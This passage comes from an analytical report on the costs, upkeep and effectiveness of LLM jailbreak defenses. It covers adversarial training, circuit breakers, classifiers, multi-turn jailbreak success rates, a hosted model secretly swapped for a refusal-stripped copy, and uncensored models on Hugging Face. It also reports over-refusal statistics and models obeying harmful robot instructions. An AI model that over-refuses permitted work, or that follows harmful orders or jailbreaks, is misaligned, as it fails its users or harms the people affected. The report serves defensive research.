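Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks ten questions a day would be blocked about once every ten days. A software agent that makes 200 requests to finish a task would have an 87% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming false alarms are independent. At a 0.1% rate, the chance is 18%. Hosts that serve agents therefore have a strong reason to want very low false-alarm rates, and most of the guardrails in these comparisons look unsuitable for agents. Anthropic's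 choice of a 0.1% refusal rate for its classifiers is consistent with this.

### Adversarial training

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compares the computing that several methods need on Llama-3.1-8B, adapted to classify text such as film reviews. Each training step took 167 trillion calculations with latent adversarial training and 3,750 trillion, about 22 times as many, with R2D2, which attacks the text. On two smaller models, R2D2 took only five to six times as much computing as the latent method, so the Llama ratio may not apply to other models.

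In latent adversarial training with eight-step attacks, searching for the attacks takes about two thirds of the computing. The rest goes to updating the model on both the original and the attacked text. An ordinary fine-tuning step uses only the original text, so a step of latent adversarial training probably takes three to six times as much computing. On the same model, an R2D2 step would take very roughly 70 to 135 times as much as an ordinary step.

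The computing needed for adversarial training is still small after a three- to sixfold increase. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, training with attacks on the embeddings took between 13 and 17 minutes for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Research on these methods takes considerably more computing than using one of them. The experiments for *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which covered variants of three methods on four models, took at least 1,162 GPU-hours in total.

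The loss of quality is harder to accept. The embedding study measured it with AlpacaEval, in which an automated judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with answers from Davinci003, an old OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers are equally good.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Success of one text attack (GCG), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
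| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 74.6% → 7.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 84.6% → 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 11.2% → 3.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 41.8% → 18.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 41.0% → 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 71.2% → 20.6% |

All six models beat Davinci003 more than half the time before training, but only two did afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell by 40 points, while its resistance to the GCG attack improved by only 8 because it was already fairly high. The success rate of another attack, PAIR, fell further, from 41.8% to 5.0%, but few developers would release a model that had lost so much quality.

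The loss also varies, from 14 points for Qwen to 75 for Mistral, with no obvious way to predict it. A developer would have to train its own model this way to find out how much it would lose. The improved method in the same paper raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1%, but on Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the win rate further, to 29.7%, and doubled the success of an attack called BEAST.

Results on narrower tests look better. Latent adversarial training lowered the film-review classifier's accuracy only from 98% to 95%, while cutting the GCG attack's success rate from 97% to 2%. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training* found that its changes to existing methods generally preserved usefulness, as measured by multiple-choice tests and a set of harmless prompts. Choosing the right label is easier than writing a good answer, so small losses on such tests are weak evidence that a chatbot's answers would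 lose little quality.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion, or 200 times as many. Larger models might lose less quality because they have more capacity to spare, but these experiments didn't test that. A trial at that scale would also take longer than the quarter of an hour needed for a smaller model.

### Costs side by side

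Circuit breakers add surprisingly little overhead. Xu and colleagues measured five defenses and found that circuit breakers added no tokens and 0.21 seconds of delay. Llama Guard added 636 tokens, 0.82 seconds and 15.3 gigabytes of memory. Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, added 2,279 tokens and almost 30 seconds. The token counts may cover more than one exchange, so they are better for comparing defenses than for estimating the overhead of a single request. Circuit breakers also only slightly reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the study's mathematics and logic questions.

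The table puts these results together with those for TAR, the tamper-resistant method described earlier.

| Family | Lost capability | Over-refusal | Extra training | Added cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | From none to 31 points on reasoning tests (14B and 32B models); 1.3 points on MMLU (671B) | 22% to 65% of confusing harmless prompts for the stricter methods | 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips (32B) | None |
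| Safety classifier | None in the main model | Up to 22.1% of confusing prompts and 8.3% of ordinary ones | None for the main model | From almost nothing to about 8 seconds, plus memory |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 14 to 75 points of AlpacaEval win rate (2B to 8B) | No separate figure | 6 to 17 minutes (2B to 8B) | None |
| Circuit breakers | Small drop on mathematics and logic (8B) | No separate figure | Adapters only, with no attack search | No tokens; 0.21 seconds |
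| TAR | More than half of the MMLU-Pro score (8B) | Poor answers to harmless biology questions | 48,000 steps of simulated attack (8B) | None |

The figures can't be ranked against each other because each study used its own models and tests. For example, a 14-point drop in AlpacaEval win rate is not twice as bad as a 7-point drop in mathematics. The missing over-refusal figures are also a problem. Adversarial training and circuit breakers both teach a model to stop responding to certain kinds of content, so they could plausibly make it refuse legitimate requests, and a developer would want to know how often this happens before using either one.

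### Do the costs explain adoption?

Developers' use of these defenses roughly follows their costs. Refusal training is the most widely used and adds the least work, since it adds little to post-training and nothing to serving. TAR adds the most, and the audited release documents don't mention it. Embedding-based adversarial training also fits this pattern if lost quality counts as a cost alongside computing.

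However, refusal training does little harm to capability partly because developers have chosen milder versions of it. DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by 31 points, which no company selling a reasoning model would accept. A developer can limit the loss by using gentler data, mixing in ordinary tasks or stopping early, but each of these may leave the model less safe. If developers choose this way, the loss of capability affects how strictly they apply refusal training as well as whether they use it. DeepSeek's decision to limit preference rewards in R1's training, described earlier, looks like such a choice.

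These drawbacks don't explain why circuit breakers are rarely adopted. By these measurements, they need less computing than a classifier and do little harm to the model. Averaged over 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate by 77%, compared with 58% for Llama Guard. Yet several major developers have released classifiers, while none of the release documents examined earlier mention circuit breakers. In 2025, Huang and colleagues listed circuit breakers among the alternatives that industry had not widely adopted.

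The poor results of circuit breakers under adaptive attack are one possible reason, since even a small drawback is too much for a defense that a developer expects to fail. But determined attackers get past classifiers as well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Classifiers have the practical advantage of being separate from the main model. The developer trains a classifier once, releasing it doesn't change the main model's benchmark scores, and hosts pay to run it only if they want it. Circuit breakers alter the main model, and the developer has to apply them again to each new one. If something goes wrong, a host can switch off a classifier within minutes, whereas removing circuit breakers means going back to an earlier checkpoint.

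Filtering training data takes little computing, but correcting the filter's mistakes can take a lot. The measured computing therefore understates the developer's risk, and the same may be true of every method that changes the weights. Before using one, a developer has to consider both the average loss reported in a paper and the chance that its own model will fare as badly as Mistral-7B.

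## Keeping a defense current as models change

A defense trained into the weights has to be reapplied to each new checkpoint, so its upkeep depends on how often the developer releases one. From April to October 2026, DeepSeek released a new checkpoint about every five weeks.

### Six months of DeepSeek releases

The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The last two columns estimate the work needed to keep two defenses current, one trained into the weights, like circuit breakers or TAR, and the other a separate classifier that reads text. These estimates are hypothetical, since DeepSeek has not reported building circuit breakers or TAR into these models.

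| Date in 2026 | Release | What changed | Defense in the weights | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4-Pro and V4-Flash previews | New models | Train and test on both | Test with both |
| 31 July | V4-Flash, official version | New post-training; same architecture and size | Retrain and retest | Retest |
| 13 August | V4-Pro, official version | Better performance as an agent | Retrain and retest | Retest |
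| 21 August | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Accepts images | Retrain and retest | Retest; cannot check images |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | New architecture; accepts images | Rewrite the code, retrain and retest | Retest; cannot check images |
| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 | New weights only | Retrain and retest | Retest |

After the initial work in April, the defense in the weights would have needed retraining five times in under six months. The count is four without the experimental vision model and three for the main Flash line alone.

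The July update counts as a model change, even though DeepSeek described it as "only re-post-trained". If DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model, it would have discarded anything a defense had added during the preview's post-training. If it continued from the preview, part of the defense might have survived, but only a test could show how much. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* points out that DeepSeek did not explain how the new fine-tuning differed from the old.

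A defense is also less likely to survive DeepSeek's post-training of V4, because the final model learns by reproducing the output of specialist models. It can learn refusals from them because refusals appear in the text, but it probably would not learn tamper resistance, which shows only when someone changes the weights. DeepSeek would have to add tamper resistance after merging the specialists, and again for each release.

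Training-data filtering lasts longer. Filtering V4-Flash's pretraining data would also have protected the July version, which kept the same pretraining. DeepSeek would have had to filter the data again for V4.1-Flash, because it pretrained that model on 45 trillion tokens, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. It could have reused the same filter.

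The text classifier would have needed no retraining for any text-only release, because it classifies the text of an answer regardless of which model produced it. It would still need retesting, since a new model may phrase its answers differently. Images are a larger problem because a text classifier can't detect a harmful request inside a picture. A host would have had to add an image check once, whereas the defense in the weights would have needed three to five rounds of retraining. Like the other defenses, classifiers also need updates as new jailbreaks appear.

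DeepSeek now sells this kind of external check. On 13 November it let API customers turn on the safety review it uses in its app, which examines the model's input and output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Customers request the model by a general name, "deepseek-flash", so DeepSeek can presumably replace the weights without customers having to change their safety settings.

### Who has to keep up

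A developer can add a defense as a stage of the post-training it already runs for each release, as it does with refusal training. The developer then needs compute to apply the defense each time but can reuse its earlier work.

An outside group can't adapt its defense to a model until the weights are released, and it then has little time before the next version. The July version of V4-Flash reached Hugging Face on 30 July, and NVIDIA (2026) added it to its own services on 13 and 17 August. NVIDIA released a compressed copy on 31 August, and DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September. A university group that needed six weeks to adapt its defense to the July weights would have finished the day V4.1-Flash launched.

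Old checkpoints can also stay in use. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek would redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, but DeepSeek kept V4-Pro available because users wanted it. Anyone maintaining a defense for both models would have had to support two architectures. DeepSeek did retire V4-Flash and temporarily redirected its requests to V4.1-Flash. A customer who had tested a safeguard with V4-Flash could therefore have ended up using a different model without changing anything.

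Thorough retesting also takes a lot of work. TamperBench uses 40 settings for each of nine kinds of tampering, so testing all seven checkpoints in the table the same way would take 2,520 runs, on models far larger than most of those Hossain and colleagues tested.

### What breaks when a defense moves to a new model

A model's architecture can invalidate a defense's assumptions. In V4.1-Flash, for example, only the first 20 of 40 layers process the prompt, according to vLLM's serving guide, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. A probe designed to score the whole prompt at layer 30 would have almost nothing to read. The model also carries its main internal signal as four parallel copies, so anyone adapting circuit breakers would have to decide which copies to disrupt before training.

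Model size is another obstacle. Tamirisa and colleagues recommend eight A100 chips, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, for running TAR on an 8-billion-parameter model, and they had not tested their code across several machines. The 552 billion parameters in V4.1-Flash's main network would fill about 1,100 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common precision for training, and the training process would need additional memory.

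DeepSeek stores most of V4.1-Flash's weights as four-bit numbers, and rounding to that format can erase small adjustments. The available values around 1 are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that neighbouring weights share. If defense training moves a weight from 1 to 1.1, rounding moves it back to 1. Many small changes could disappear this way, so a developer would have to test the defense both before and after rounding. Other companies then make their own compressed versions, and each is one more model to test. NVIDIA, for example, compressed both the V4-Flash preview and the July version.

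Chat templates cause more mundane failures. A template puts a conversation into the format a model learned in training, with markers that show who is speaking. Training and testing tools often read it from a standard file, but V4.1-Flash comes without that file, and vLLM needs a special setting to format the model's prompts. A defense script that expects the file may crash. It would be worse if the script ran with the wrong markers and produced a plausible but meaningless result.

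Even settings with the same name can differ. "High" reasoning effort means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's API and 50 on vLLM. A safety test run at "high" through the API therefore doesn't cover the "high" setting on a host using vLLM.

The October update caused none of these problems because it changed only the weights. vLLM has not repeated its own hardware checks and performance measurements on the new weights, which is reasonable because the new model has the same size and structure, so speed and memory use should not change. Refusals depend on the weights, so any tests of them would need to be repeated.

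### Access to activations in serving software

Probes need to read a model's activations while it serves users. vLLM now provides some access to activations, although researchers often describe serving engines as providing none. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documents a built-in way to save activations from chosen layers to files.

In version 0.18.0, vLLM added a feature for extracting hidden states, a model's internal activations. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms explains that the feature mainly serves people who train draft models, small models that speed up a main model by guessing its next tokens. It was not designed for safety. Some draft-model developers had been patching vLLM themselves, a "large maintenance burden" because its internals kept changing. Most deployments don't need activations, so the feature's designers tried to avoid any extra work for everyone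 else.

A host would find vLLM's feature for saving activations awkward for checking live traffic. Activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens, and the standard version of the feature writes them to disk. By default, it saves activations for the prompt but not for the answer. It also uses the setting that normally turns on a draft model, so a host would probably lose the draft model's speed-up, which Schmitt-Ulms puts at up to two to five times.

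Standard vLLM can't change activations, which rules out defenses that steer a model away from harmful answers. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write that it also prevents defenses from detecting hostile prompts through attention patterns, which show how strongly the model links different parts of its input. Their plug-in, developed at IBM, supports both, but it needs a configuration file for each model. The example for Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads, the components that compute these patterns, and a different model would need its own list.

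Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle. In a test reported in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), detecting prompt injection through the plug-in raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds. Asking the model itself to check the prompt raised it to 1.153 seconds.

Ko and Chen also surveyed more than 600 conference papers and gave vLLM's built-in feature a "programmability" score of 12%, against 100% for their plug-in. The score is apparently the share of published methods that each can support, but they don't explain how they calculated it, and they are promoting the plug-in. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), however, describes the plug-in as supporting only a limited number of hooks (points where outside code can read or change the model's calculations). It also notes that a similar debugging feature in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's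 serving engine, works only in that engine.

Plug-ins also need maintenance. *vLLM-Lens* can also read and alter activations, and like Khatri's probe extension, it has to match them to requests. Khatri's extension supports only one minor version of vLLM, while V4.1-Flash needs version 0.31.0 or later. A host that stayed on an older version to keep its probe could not follow the guide for serving V4.1-Flash.

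Defenses that only adjust the probability of each next token can use an official vLLM interface, described in *Custom Logits Processors*. But vLLM's developers warn that this interface may soon change, and vLLM already rejects code that doesn't fit the current version.

### The same defense on two models

Even a defense that needs no access to the weights may not work equally well on another model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested a defense that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers it. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B.

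Each figure comes from only 20 prompts. The rise from 10 successes to 12 on Mistral could easily be due to chance. The gap between 12 successes on Mistral and one on Llama is much less likely to be due to chance.

The judge is a bigger worry than the sample size. Niloy and Rahaman used a program that looked for standard refusal phrases, and it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In their main experiment, at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 recorded successes were such refusals, so its 45% baseline is probably too high, which would exaggerate the benefit of paraphrasing. Each model also did its own paraphrasing, so the defense differed between the two models.

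These results, which Niloy and Rahaman call provisional, are too weak to show how often a defense fails to carry over, but they fit the mixed results that Pratap and colleagues found on Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. Some simple defenses may carry over better. In their test, Niloy and Rahaman found that a self-reminder like the one Bayoumi and colleagues tried cut attack success by 40 percentage points on both models, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse.

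### Public code and its upkeep

Missing code is not the main barrier to reuse, since 16 of the 20 jailbreak defenses (80%) in the survey by Xu and colleagues have public code. The share is similar for attacks, at 28 of 34 (82%).

Portability is a bigger limitation. Xu and colleagues class 10 of the 20 defenses as specific to a model, including all seven that retrain the model. Only nine defenses both transfer between models and have public code.

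Public code can also fall behind the models people use. Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR's code in August 2024. That October they found contaminated data in their training set, trained a new model and asked people to use it for evaluations. But an index entry shows that when the repository was a little over a year old, its code had not changed in nine months. It had no numbered releases, and its ready-made scripts were for Llama-3-8B. The instructions still listed support for more models and for several machines as future work.

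This one repository, chosen because outside researchers have retested TAR, is not enough to establish how common such neglect is. Inactivity also doesn't prove that the code has stopped working, since research code may be finished once it reproduces the paper. The two open issues could mean few bugs or few users. Others can also continue the work elsewhere, as Hossain and colleagues did when they rebuilt TAR and applied it to Qwen3-8B, a model newer than the original code.

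The inactivity means that a developer could not expect a ready-made version of TAR for a new model. Its own engineers would have to port the defense, and a university group has little reason to do that work once the paper is out.

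## Tests of released models and hosting providers

A model may decline most harmful requests even if its developer adopted none of the academic defenses. Outside testers can check whether it does by sending such requests to the released model, regardless of what the developer documented. If undocumented safety work is common, models should do better in these tests than one would expect from their release documents.

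### One message or a whole conversation

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models. The researchers sent each model 1,024 separate prompts and also ran multi-turn attacks, in which an automated attacker works towards the harmful content gradually over several messages. Another language model judged whether the attacks succeeded.

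| Model | Attack success, one message | Attack success, conversation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 times |
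| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 times |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.1% with one message to 64.2% over a conversation. Chang and colleagues conclude that the models can't maintain their safeguards in a long exchange. But repetition could explain much of the increase, because each new message gives the attacker another chance. Seven independent tries, each with a 13.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 63% of the time. The single-message score is a poor guide to what a persistent user can get out of a model. Qwen3-32B did better than Gemma-3-1B on single messages but failed more than three times as often in conversations.

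Attack success depended more on the model than on the technique. Across five conversational techniques, success ranged from 89% to 95% against Mistral Large-2 and from 36% to 43% against gpt-oss-20b.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco attribute the differences to the developers' priorities. Meta, for example, tells companies building on Llama that they are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral acknowledges that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. This explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from the developers' reports and didn't test it. The models also differ in size. Gemma-3-1B has one billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, so Gemma may have done well partly because it loses track of long conversations or can't write a usable harmful answer. Cisco also sells the testing service the team used, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

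Of the eight models, GLM-4.5-Air is the most relevant to whether developers do safety work they don't document. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-related data curation in the documents for GLM-4.5. Yet single-prompt attacks succeeded less than half as often against the Air version as against DeepSeek-V3.1, and it did better in conversations than Phi-4, whose documents include a paragraph on such curation. Ordinary refusal training, which the audit didn't cover, or refusals inherited from other companies' models could explain these results.

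### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 46 open-weight and 26 proprietary models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received the same 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. The model could refuse or respond with a plan built from the robot's eleven skills. GPT-5.4 counted a response as a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

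The median violation rate was 72.8% for the open-weight models and 23.7% for the proprietary ones. None of the instructions used a jailbreak, so these figures measure how often models refuse plain requests and provide little evidence of how well they resist jailbreaks.

Differences in the weights may not explain the whole gap between the open-weight and proprietary models. Nakao and Takemoto ran the open-weight models on their own machines but reached the proprietary ones through OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services, which may add their own filters. A filter can make a large difference, as DeepSeek's did for R1.

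The open-weight group also includes models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and newer and larger models generally did better. In a statistical model of the group, an increase of one standard deviation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, lowered the violation rate by 10.5 percentage points. A release date one standard deviation later lowered it by 13 points. After allowing for both, model family explained almost none of the remaining variation.

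That is hard to reconcile with the Cisco team's explanation that the developer's priorities matter most, but it doesn't refute it. The analysis covered only four model families, and a later release date may reflect better safety training, since the models were released over more than two years. All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, including those with 70 billion parameters.

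A model's measured resistance can depend heavily on the test. Gemma-3-1B was the most resistant model in Cisco's conversations, but its violation rate in the robot study was above 80%. A very small model may be unable to write convincing malware but still able to instruct a robot to push a patient out of bed.

The safer models did not simply refuse everything. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one, and the 72 models refused 11.9% of the harmless versions on average. Across all the models, the rate of refusing harmless instructions did not correlate with the rate of obeying harmful ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

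A host could try to make up for weak refusals with a self-reminder, a note telling the model to behave safely. On the 17 models with the highest violation rates, it lowered the average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Bayoumi and colleagues had found a much larger benefit on Llama-3.1-8B. The note probably helps most when a model already tends fairly strongly to refuse. It can also make a model refuse harmless instructions. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, refused 7.0% of them without the note and 96.3% with it, which would make the robot useless.

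Companies that adapt an open-weight model can't assume that its safety will stay the same. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they came from. Seven had fewer violations than their originals, and the other seven did not.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), the model refused none of the tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports.

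CAISI's own results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But it appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

A model can have both properties because its developer decides separately which requests it should refuse and how hard those refusals should be to overcome. GLM-5.2 apparently refuses a fairly narrow range of requests but resists jailbreaks on those requests better than its Chinese peers. A jailbreak test limited to requests that the model normally refuses would not reveal how narrow the range is. SaferAI's result doesn't show that Z.AI's refusal training failed, because Z.AI may never have trained the model to refuse those tasks, many of which security professionals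 carry out as part of their jobs.

### Working back from a refusal to a method

None of these tests can identify the defense behind a result. A refusal to write malware may read much the same whether it comes from refusal training, adversarial training, a hidden instruction to the model or a classifier's stock reply. Cisco's testers had no advance information about what guardrails, if any, surrounded the models.

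More targeted tests could narrow down which defenses are in use. Running the weights on one's own machine removes anything a host has added, so any remaining refusals come from the model. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples shows whether its safeguards resist tampering. Nonsense answers may be a sign of circuit breakers. Refusal training and adversarial training are harder to tell apart because both produce ordinary refusals, and a model trained to refuse on a large, varied set of examples might score as well as one trained against live attacks.

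Tests are better at showing that a model lacks an effective defense than that it has one. Jailbreaks succeeded against Mistral Large-2 in 93% of Cisco's conversations, so it is very unlikely to have an effective defense that Mistral didn't document. The scores for GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-20b make such a defense harder to rule out.

### Fifty-three hours without refusals

An attack on a hosting provider showed how much a hosted model's safety can depend on which weights are running. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an intruder replaced the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model behind one of the company's services with a publicly available copy that had its refusals removed. The replacement ran from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November. The intruder left the chat template and serving settings unchanged.

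Prime Intellect later compared the two models on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The company also ran GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and τ-bench, which measures how well a model works as an agent. It gives no scores but reports that the substitution did not affect them. A customer running such tests would not have detected the substitution.

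The original V4.1-Flash refused 600 of the 653 prompts, or 92%, although DeepSeek's chapters on how it trained and evaluated the earlier V4 models mention no safety training. DeepSeek may have added some for V4.1-Flash, or the model may have inherited its refusals from other models. But a rate this high makes it more likely that DeepSeek continued safety training through the V4 series without describing it, and it is better evidence of undocumented refusal training than GLM-4.5-Air's scores.

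Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that the incident became public when an OpenRouter customer posted an email from the company. In the email, OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to hosts such as Prime Intellect, told the affected customers that an attacker with administrative access was responsible. Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November, nine days after the substitution ended.

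Neither account explains how the problem was first noticed, so we can't conclude that Prime Intellect never monitored refusals, but the altered model kept answering customers for more than two days. Hosts have reason to watch for slow responses, errors and poor answers because customers complain about them, whereas few customers would complain that a model was refusing fewer requests.

A host could check refusals regularly at very little cost by sending its own service ten prompts an hour, drawn at random from the three sets above, and raising an alarm if the model refused five or fewer. The original model would refuse about nine on average. If the results were independent, false alarms would occur about once in 1,700 checks, or every ten weeks. The substitute would usually refuse none, so the host would detect the substitution within an hour or so.

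A host could also compare the digital fingerprints of its weight files and the official release. This would detect an accidental mix-up, but an intruder with administrative access might disable the comparison. The intruder at Prime Intellect also used a proxy, a program that can redirect requests, so checking the weight files might not have been enough. Testing the service from outside avoids this problem unless the intruder can recognise the test prompts.

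Prime Intellect does not log customers' requests, which protects their privacy, and it found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any. Without logs, however, the company can't determine how many harmful requests the substitute answered. It advised customers who had depended on the model's refusals to review the outputs themselves.

### Who supplies the outside check

A safety classifier in front of the model would have limited the damage, whichever weights were being served. Prime Intellect's notice doesn't mention one, and its advice to customers suggests that some of them relied only on the model's own refusals.

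The protection around a DeepSeek model depends on how someone reaches it.

| Route to the model | Safety check outside the model | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Review of input and output | DeepSeek | In use by 13 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek's API | The same review, if the customer turns it on | The customer | Available since 13 November 2026 |
| Prime Intellect's hosted V4.1-Flash | None mentioned in its notice | Customers who had relied on refusals | Notice of 19 November 2026 |
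| A downloaded copy | Whatever the user installs | The user | From the release of the weights |

DeepSeek's review is therefore on by default in the app but closer to a companion tool in the API, where customers who never read about the option won't have it. Making the check optional has some advantages, since a children's education service and a security firm need different rules, and false alarms add up at a large host. The drawback is that protection depends on each customer choosing to use it.

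Developers such as Meta and OpenAI pass on some of this responsibility from the start. If the host then leaves the check to the customer, an app builder two steps away from the developer has to notice that nobody else has supplied a check. OpenRouter's customers were another step away, since some may not have known which company was running the model.

### Uncensored copies on Hugging Face

The intruder at Prime Intellect didn't have to remove the refusals from DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, because someone had already published a copy without them less than two months after the model's launch. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) found 15,865 uploads there with names containing labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". After merging duplicates, it counted 6,644 distinct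 models as of 4 July 2026. Users had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days.

Other counts differ, largely because they cover different things. The 10a Labs figures given earlier count original models and compressed repackagings separately. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models a year before ThreatDown's census, but that total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is Mistral's own release rather than an altered copy. The number of models has grown rapidly. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models of one common type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

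ThreatDown, which sells protection against the threats it describes, relied on the publishers' labels and did not test the models. Most of the labels are probably accurate, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested a random sample of 84 models from its own list and found that all were uncensored. The 22 million downloads could come from far fewer people, because an automated system can download the same file repeatedly.

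Hugging Face's rules cover some of these copies. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces part of the site's content policy as it stood in May 2026. The policy prohibits content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. These clauses don't mention the removal of refusals. A general-purpose model without refusals will write malware on request, but its publisher can say that it wasn't designed for that. Willingness to help can't separate prohibited models from permitted ones either, because GLM-5.2 helps with exploits as released.

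Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company enforced its policy unevenly. In early October it removed a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader was still offering another copy of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts openly marketed models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed the first copy and left the other models up.

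Hugging Face may have had reasons it didn't disclose, but it seems to have removed one of the uploader's models because of its name while leaving up another with much the same abilities. If Hugging Face judges models mainly by how publishers describe them, a publisher can comply by choosing a blander description.

The unevenness may come partly from moderators' reliance on user reports. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that users can report a model, which opens a public discussion. A model that nobody reports may stay up even if it clearly breaks the rules. Similarly, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the company removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes after journalists investigated them, but many others remained. Most of the users identified in an earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts.

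These copies become more dangerous as the original models improve. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages but could not control what others did with the weights afterwards. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

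### The case for keeping them available

People who defend uncensored copies point out that refusals also obstruct legitimate work. Security researchers need to write and study attacks to stop them, and NPR's interviewees also mention police simulations of terrorist attacks. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the guardrails on American models hampered the company's defense and it turned to a Chinese open-source model, according to Fortune (2026). This is a good argument against over-refusal and for access to open-weight models, but a weaker one for removing every refusal, since a model with looser limits was apparently enough.

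The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals from models told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable. He thinks reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make existing power structures permanent. He sees a model as an information tool, much like a search engine, that criminals will inevitably use along with everyone else.

Critics reply that distribution changes who can misuse a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone without restriction is different. Woodward accepts that these models are valuable to security professionals, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The report also quotes Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games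 technology, who believes the potential benefits don't justify the risks, particularly because nobody can take back control after release.

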